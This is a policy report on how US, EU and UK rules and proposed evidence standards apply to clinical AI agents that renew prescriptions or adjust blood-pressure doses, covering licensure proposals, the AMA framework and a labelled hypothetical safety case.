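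Utah could suspend its own rules for Doctronic's prescription renewals, but a state can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Not intervening is an enforcement decision that the agency can reverse, not a finding that the AI is safe.

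The FDA has made a more formal exception in a pilot called TEMPO. Selected companies may offer digital devices for certain chronic diseases within a Medicare payment programme without the FDA enforcing the usual requirement for authorisation before sale. The pilot is open only to devices without a potential for serious risk to patients. By August 2026 it had four participants, according to MedTech Dive.

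Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the four products use generative AI. One, from Cadence Solutions, helps physicians and nurses adjust blood-pressure medication, which is close to the work of the renewal agent. Companies in the pilot must collect and report data on how their devices perform in use. Much of the evidence for these products will therefore arrive after patients have started using them. That may be acceptable while clinicians adjust the medication, but it would be a poor basis for letting the software do so alone.

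Officials have said fairly little about agents specifically. Landi (2026) reports in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* that clinical AI has become a top priority for the agency that runs Medicare. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asked in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI whether agents need additional evaluation or oversight because they act over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review.

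Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's ideas, none of them binding yet, for sorting and testing generative AI medical devices. One scale would measure how independently the software acts, and the other how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Tests of an agent might cover whether it recognises tool errors and waits for a person before an irreversible action. The FDA also suggests that not every device would need a prospective study.

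### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) also defines a device by its maker's intended purpose, but it has no general exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Software is normally a device if it processes an individual patient's data to support diagnosis or treatment, even when a clinician makes the final decision, but not if it only stores, transmits or retrieves records.

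Rule 11 sets the risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The renewal agent would probably be in at least class IIb, since a wrong renewal can put a patient in hospital. The rule's wording fits software that informs a decision better than software that makes one, so an agent's maker would need to justify the classification carefully.

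For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark and be sold. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate. Every maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned assessment of the clinical data on the device. EU guidance for software uses the same three steps as the document the FDA withdrew.

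This evaluation doesn't always require a new trial. A maker can sometimes use data from an equivalent device, but the two must have similar technical and clinical characteristics, including their software algorithms. A maker would struggle to show that an agent built on a language model is equivalent to an older calculator. For some software, the maker can also rely on past patient data, or justify using performance tests without clinical data. After launch, the maker must keep collecting evidence and report serious incidents.

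A hospital that builds an agent for its own patients can use it without a CE mark under certain conditions. For example, the hospital must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs, and the agent must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.

The AI Act (2024/1689) adds duties for high-risk AI. An AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers most software in class IIa or above. The act separately lists a few other high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, test its accuracy and robustness, and build in automatic logging. The maker can combine the paperwork for the act and the device rules, and one notified body can assess both.

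The act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risk and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must choose overseers with suitable training and authority, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The law does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

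Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the current dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for separately listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If an agent is already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, they will generally apply to it only after its design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. For now, the device rules set most of the evidence requirements for makers of medical agents.

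### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Northern Ireland follows the current EU device rules. The MHRA says a general-purpose language model is not a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model that a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose probably is a device.

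The British rules put much decision-support software in class I, the lowest class. The maker must still carry out a clinical evaluation, but no outside body checks the evidence before the maker declares compliance and registers the product with the MHRA. The same renewal adviser could therefore need a notified body's assessment in France but only its maker's declaration in England. The MHRA wants to move more software into higher classes. It also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work out how to test difficult products, but taking part doesn't replace the legal requirements.

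England adds two clinical safety standards for health software in publicly funded care, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log and write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

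For the renewal agent, the manufacturer might record the hazard that the agent renews lisinopril for a patient with high potassium, which could happen if it relies on an old blood result. The control might be software that blocks the renewal unless there is a blood result from after the patient started their newest drug, and a test of that block would be the evidence. Under DCB0160, the hospital then has to consider its own setting. If its record system doesn't return results from outside laboratories, the manufacturer's test doesn't cover the whole hazard, and the hospital needs another control.

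These standards come closer than device clearance to testing an agent's permissions and stop controls where it will be used. But they set no minimum amount of evidence for the safety argument they require. Neither specifies a trial, a number of cases or an acceptable error rate, and no regulator has to approve the safety case before launch. A thorough safety officer could demand a silent trial and a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors, while another might accept a vendor's demonstration.

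Drafting tools face more scrutiny in England than in the United States. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes advises that products that use generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to be medical devices, while products that only transcribe are not. Both kinds need the two safety cases.

### Drafting, recommending and acting

The table compares three versions of an agent. It assumes that a company sells the product and that no special pilot applies.

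| | Drafts a visit note for a clinician to sign | Recommends a renewal to a clinician | Sends a renewal without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually outside the device rules, with no evidence required before sale | Exempt if it meets the four conditions; otherwise usually 510(k), often without a new clinical study | Probably a device: 510(k) with a suitable predicate, otherwise De Novo or premarket approval |
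| European Union | Outside the device rules if it only records; a device if it interprets data for diagnosis or treatment | Clinical evaluation, checked by a notified body; AI Act duties from August 2028 | The same, possibly in a higher class, with oversight suited to its greater autonomy |
| England | Two safety cases; probably also a device if it summarises with generative AI | Two safety cases and a clinical evaluation, often without an outside check | The same, with a risk class that depends on its function |

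Device authorisation wouldn't by itself allow the third agent to prescribe. UK medicines law, for example, lists the professions that may prescribe, and software is not among them. A vendor would need either a change in prescribing law or a human prescriber who remains legally responsible for each order.

The approval step has its largest legal effect in the United States. A vendor may take the agent out of FDA review by adding a clinician who can review the evidence and approve each renewal, and it would not have to show that clinicians catch the agent's mistakes. A US hospital that buys an exempt agent may therefore be the first organisation outside the vendor to examine its evidence. In the EU, the same step could reduce the agent's risk, but the maker would still need a clinical evaluation.

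## What evidence standards have been proposed, and where do they disagree?

Most proposals would start an agent with little authority and give it more as evidence builds. They differ on how much evidence each step needs, what care the agent should be compared with, which patients should be included first, and how much evidence can wait until after deployment. All the proposals are voluntary unless a regulator, accreditor or legislature adopts them.

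### Evidence in stages

Researchers tend to favour exposing patients to the agent gradually, starting with a silent trial, then having clinicians approve its proposals, and ending with a randomised trial. An agent that does badly at one stage does not reach the patients in the next.

*Agentic AI in medicine* distinguishes a system's sophistication from how thoroughly it has been validated. The review proposes evaluating six things: task performance, reliability of the process, traceable evidence, safety, clinical usefulness and results at outside sites. For example, a team of ten cooperating models that has only answered benchmark questions is sophisticated but almost unvalidated.

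The main weakness of a staged approach is how long it takes. If the silent trial takes three months, supervised use six months, and the randomised trial a year including analysis, the developer may have replaced the model two or three times by the end. The trial results would then apply to an agent no longer in use.

Reporting guidelines make such studies easier to judge. DECIDE-AI, a checklist from 2022, covers early, small studies of AI decision support in live care. Researchers using it report the system's version, who used it, how it fitted into their work and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI is a similar guideline for randomised trials. But good reporting does not prove that an agent is safe, because a paper could satisfy every item on the checklist while showing that the agent harmed patients.

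### Standards that rise with autonomy

PHTI's November 2025 workshop included health systems, insurers, developers, investors, academics and federal agencies. One theme was that evidence requirements should rise with clinical risk. In PHTI's example, a review of past cases may be enough for an assistive tool, but a tool that starts treatment by itself may need prospective monitoring against minimum standards, called "safety floors". These standards could become stricter if adverse events became more common.

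The workshop also discussed "principles-based validation" as a way to cope with frequent updates. A regulator or purchaser would define a principle, such as "safe medication adjustment", and decide how much evidence it requires. A company would validate its dosing logic against that principle once. It could then reuse the logic in later products by showing that they conform, and update the underlying model without a full resubmission.

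This could work if the dosing logic is a separate program, like UpDoc's calculator. If a language model chooses the dose, the product has no separate logic to carry over, and a new model may choose differently. The company would then have to rerun its test cases to show that the product still conforms, which is close to validating each version. A mistake in the original validation would also spread to every product that relied on it.

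PHTI held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what participants said but not who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a call for lighter evidence came from a rural physician or an investor.

### Licensing software like a clinician

US device rules suit a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, such as software that classifies lung lesions. A clinical agent can do many tasks and may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's add-ons. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, therefore propose licensing such systems much as states license clinicians. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels:

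| | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | A degree, national exams and supervised training | Tests of defined skills, then a supervised pilot at accredited centres |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | The same, with guidance on oversight for each function |
| In each hospital | The hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | An AI committee grants privileges and can switch the system off |
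| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board can fine, suspend or revoke | A board can require fixes, suspend or revoke, and keeps a public record |

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, apply licensure to agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They base their argument on the shortage of clinicians. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said that AI which helps existing clinicians work faster can't close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits what it can do.

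Under their plan, an AI would have to score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last a year or two. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the licensing system, and its certification would bind the states. In Bergman's example of a rural clinic, the licensed AI might take histories and recommend next steps but still not prescribe without a clinician.

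At the state level, the Cicero Institute, a policy group, presents its model *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a "fast lane" for companies that would otherwise wait years for federal device approval. ALEC, an organisation that drafts model bills for state legislators, has a similar *Clinical AI Services Act*, and the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, introduced in 2026, would create a "board of autonomous medical practice". In ALEC's version, the company that operates the AI holds the licence, which makes it easier to say whom a patient can sue.

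The exam is the weakest part of Bergman and colleagues' plan. Language models have done well on medical licensing questions since 2023, so the test would exclude few leading models. It measures knowledge, while the errors described in earlier sections often came from missing data, skipped checks and orders the agent never sent. The supervised period is much more informative, provided the reviewers are independent and someone follows the patients. Bressman and colleagues' version tests only once a year, which would be too infrequent for an agent whose model changes every few months.

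Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, find the licensing proposal clever but incomplete. They expect some central regulation to remain necessary, because someone would still need to assess each model's potential for harm before use. They also doubt whether licensing boards could acquire enough AI expertise, and note that the proposal does not settle who would be liable for errors.

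### The AMA's framework and its case against licensing

In October 2026, the AMA published a governance framework that would let agents take on clinical functions without being licensed as physicians. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes its central principle, which is that agents need supporting evidence to perform clinical functions and must keep performing well. The framework's four questions concern which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. The AMA also wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to risk.

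Those principles don't specify how much evidence is needed. For an agent that changes doses, one hospital might accept 500 successful test cases while another demands a randomised trial, and both could say their agent was supported by evidence.

The framework also has to fit a policy that the AMA's delegates adopted in June, which describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The two are compatible if an agent acts within limits that a physician sets and supervises, but harder to reconcile if the agent changes treatment without a physician's involvement.

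In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" and that patients deserve a physician who understands their individual needs (*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

There are good arguments for this position, though physicians have an obvious interest in it. A medical licence works partly because a physician can lose a career over a serious mistake, but the threat of suspension does not deter software. Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of competence for an AI. A person who passes has usually spent years with patients, whereas the models in the Bean trial did far worse with real users than on a benchmark. Finally, a physician who misunderstands a drug interaction endangers only their own patients, while the same mistake in a licensed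 agent could affect every clinic that uses it.

Supporters of licensing can answer some of these objections. ALEC proposes making the company the licence holder, which would give the regulator someone to fine, although a small company may close rather than pay. Supervised practice would reveal some of what an exam misses. When a patient would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, the AI may not be replacing any physician's judgement. The AMA's alternative depends on physician oversight, which also needs evidence that it works, because reviewers in several experiments missed many of the AI's errors.

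The two sides are closer than the word "licence" suggests. Bressman and colleagues compare AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as physicians, and they want supervision to vary with the task. A regulator could require the most useful part of their plan, supervised practice with independent review, without issuing licences. It would still have to decide when supervision may end, which is what the AMA and Bergman disagree about most.

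### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance in September 2025. It covers seven areas:

- governance
- privacy and transparency
- data security
- monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
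- staff training

The two organisations also planned practical playbooks and a voluntary certification.

The guidance could spread good practices quickly, because hospitals already prepare for the Joint Commission's inspections. But a hospital can follow it by setting up a committee, training staff and monitoring quality without deciding what result would make it switch an agent off. The guidance was also written for healthcare AI in general. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that advises, so a committee that only checks a model's output may never test what the agent can do.

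### Randomised trials or faster methods?

PHTI's participants doubted that anyone could run a randomised trial for every model, let alone every version, but other experts want trials to be standard. Much of this disagreement disappears when a trial has a specific question to answer.

Take an agent that adjusts blood-pressure medicines. If systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg between patients, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5 mmHg difference is

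*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/5)² ≈ 141

Blood pressure responds within weeks, so a trial of about 280 patients could finish in a few months. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled more than 9,000 patients in about four months. Randomised trials have already tested assistive and semi-autonomous blood-pressure tools, and those cited by PHTI found modest reductions in blood pressure.

Faster methods, such as a pilot with no control group, can overstate an agent's benefit. Clinics tend to enrol patients after a high blood pressure reading. A patient whose reading is usually 150 but is 158 that day will probably measure lower next time without any treatment, and the pilot would count part of that fall as a success for the agent. The study PHTI cites for autonomous coaching, a higher level of autonomy, had no control group.

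The sceptics are right that testing every update for rare harms in a trial is unrealistic, because detecting a difference can take tens of thousands of patients, as in the earlier renewal example. A reasonable compromise is to run one trial of the whole service, including its rules for updating the model, and to retest later versions on saved cases. The clinic could also keep randomly assigning a small share of patients to usual care, to keep a comparison group when the model changes. Doing so stops being fair to those patients once the benefit is clear.

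### Which care should the agent be compared with?

PHTI's participants felt strongly that agents should be compared with the care patients receive now in that area, not with ideal care. According to PHTI, only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend, and only one in four people with high blood pressure has it under control. Holding agents to a standard that few clinics meet could keep a useful agent from people who currently get no treatment.

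That is a good argument for allowing the agent, but a weaker one for preferring it to the alternatives. Suppose 25% of a clinic's patients have their condition under control. An agent would raise this to 40%, and a pharmacist who phones patients would raise it to 60%, at a higher cost that the clinic could still afford. If the clinic compares the agent only with present care, it may never consider the pharmacist.

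Current care also varies between patients in the same clinic, so someone whose physician already checks every reading could be worse off with the agent even if the average improves. Some rules shouldn't depend on local standards. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so an agent must not raise the dose for a pregnant patient, no matter how often the clinic's staff make that mistake.

PHTI reports that poorly resourced health systems might accept a lower threshold of evidence where the alternatives are demonstrably worse. This confuses how well the agent must perform with how sure the health system must be of its performance. Poor current care is a reason to accept a less capable agent, but it doesn't make a small, uncontrolled study better evidence that the agent is an improvement. Patients with few other options are also less likely to see a physician who would notice the agent's mistakes.

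### Low-risk patients first, or those with most to gain?

PHTI's participants disagreed about which patients to start with. Starting with low-risk patients is safer, but sicker patients and those with little access to care have more to gain. PHTI's executive summary suggests testing in lower-risk groups and then expanding quickly.

The better choice depends on how well the clinic knows the agent's rate of harm. The following figures are hypothetical:

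| Per 1,000 patients a year | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events prevented | 1 | 10 |
| Serious harms caused, as estimated | 0.5 | 4 |
| Net benefit | 0.5 | 6 |
| Net benefit if the true harm is three times the estimate | −0.5 | −2 |

Starting with low-risk patients gives up most of the benefit if the estimate is right, but if it is much too low, starting with high-risk patients does four times as much damage. Starting with low-risk patients therefore makes sense while the estimate is poor, but only if the clinic uses that time to improve it. These patients have few serious events, so a year without any is little evidence of how the agent would treat an 85-year-old with kidney disease.

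Clinical risk and access to care are also separate. A 45-year-old with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, no other illness and no regular physician has low clinical risk and a lot to gain. PHTI lists newly diagnosed and underserved patients as two priority groups, and it would be sensible to start with people in both. The clinic would need to call them regularly, because nobody else may be checking on them.

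### Proof beforehand or monitoring afterwards?

PHTI favours assessing safety and effectiveness at the start and relying more on monitoring after launch. Monitoring is necessary because no study before launch covers every patient or future version. How much pre-launch evidence monitoring can replace depends on the potential harm.

Very low blood pressure shows up on a home monitor within days, and a clinician can reverse the dose change. Kidney injury is harder to trace to the agent because patients get it for many other reasons. Suppose a group of clinics normally sees 20 hospital admissions a month for kidney injury, and the agent adds two. Given ordinary random variation, the clinics would need about 40 months of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and by then the agent would have caused about 80 extra admissions.

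Clinics can catch harm sooner by monitoring earlier signs, such as a jump in creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, but only if patients have the blood test. So the evidence before launch should concentrate on harms that are severe, irreversible or hard to notice, leaving more of the common, visible and reversible ones to monitoring. Someone also needs to decide beforehand which result would stop the agent.

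### A safety case for a blood-pressure agent

A safety case can bring these kinds of evidence together by dividing a main claim into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. Health software in England already needs one. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) adapt the method to agents. Their "autonomy safety case" links an agent's authority to evidence from the setting where it works and to the remaining risks.

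Liu and Liu classify each task and action separately, on a scale from A0 (information only) to A4 (adaptive management by the AI). Medda and Gong use the same labels for different levels. In Liu and Liu's scale, the two most important boundaries are at A2, where the agent can prepare an order that is ready to send but a clinician must authorise that order, and A3, where the agent can act within set limits without a clinician authorising each case. Liu and Liu treat more autonomy as optional, and say their worked examples don't establish that delegated action is safe.

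The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to go ahead. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that those involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for an agent therefore needs a reviewer who doesn't work for the vendor, and it needs to state what result would refute each claim.

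The author invented the example below, including the clinic, the claims, the tests and every number. Only the level of autonomy, which matches PHTI's level 3 (supervised autonomy), comes from a published proposal.

Here is an illustrative top claim: "For adults with uncomplicated high blood pressure at this clinic, version 4 of the agent can change the doses of lisinopril and amlodipine, one step at a time, without a clinician's approval. It will control blood pressure about as well as current care and cause no more serious harm."

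| Sub-claim (illustration) | Evidence (illustration) | Result that would defeat it (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** the agent chooses a safe dose and recognises when to hand over | A silent trial with one decision for each of 2,000 patients, which independent physicians judge without knowing who made it | 13 or more unsafe decisions, or a much higher rate in any one group of patients |
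| **Human review:** clinicians respond correctly and in time when an alarm sounds | 100 staged alarms during normal work, including nights and weekends | One alarm for dangerously low pressure waits more than an hour, or clinicians handle more than five alarms wrongly |
| **Governance:** the agent stays within its limits, stops on command and leaves a usable record | Forbidden orders sent straight to the software, stop drills, and 50 cases for an outsider to reconstruct from the log | One forbidden order goes through, one dose change follows a stop, or the outsider can't reconstruct one case |
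| **Patient outcomes:** patients do about as well as with present care | A three-month randomised trial with 141 patients in each group, and telephone calls about falls, fainting and hospital visits | The trial can't rule out that systolic pressure is 5 mmHg worse with the agent, or clearly more patients faint or fall |

The limit is 13 because of the silent trial's size: with 12 unsafe decisions in 2,000, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but with 13 it can't. The fourth sub-claim is necessary because an agent could choose reasonable doses, work with attentive clinicians and obey every limit, and patients could still ignore its messages.

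Even if all four sub-claims hold, the evidence supports only part of the top claim. If none of the 141 patients in the agent's group suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, by the rule of three. The clinic therefore can't claim "no more serious harm", but it could claim "serious harm in fewer than about 2% of patients over three months". A named person would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable for a first group of patients. If it is too high, the clinic needs more supervised cases before it gives the agent this authority.

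The case can also hold for some patients but not others. Suppose the silent trial finds nine unsafe decisions, which is within the limit, but eight of them concern the 160 patients over 80, or 5% of that group. Most of the eight occurred because the agent raised doses for people who get dizzy when they stand. The clinic should exclude patients over 80 from the claim, and from the software's permissions, until the developer fixes the problem and repeats the test.

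If clinicians fail the alarm test instead, the agent may still be good at choosing doses. Liu and Liu recommend withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it no longer hold. The clinic could move dose changes from A3 to A2, where the agent prepares each change and a clinician decides whether to send it. The clinic would then need to test how many unsafe changes those clinicians catch, because reviewing dose changes is a different task from responding to the staged alarms.
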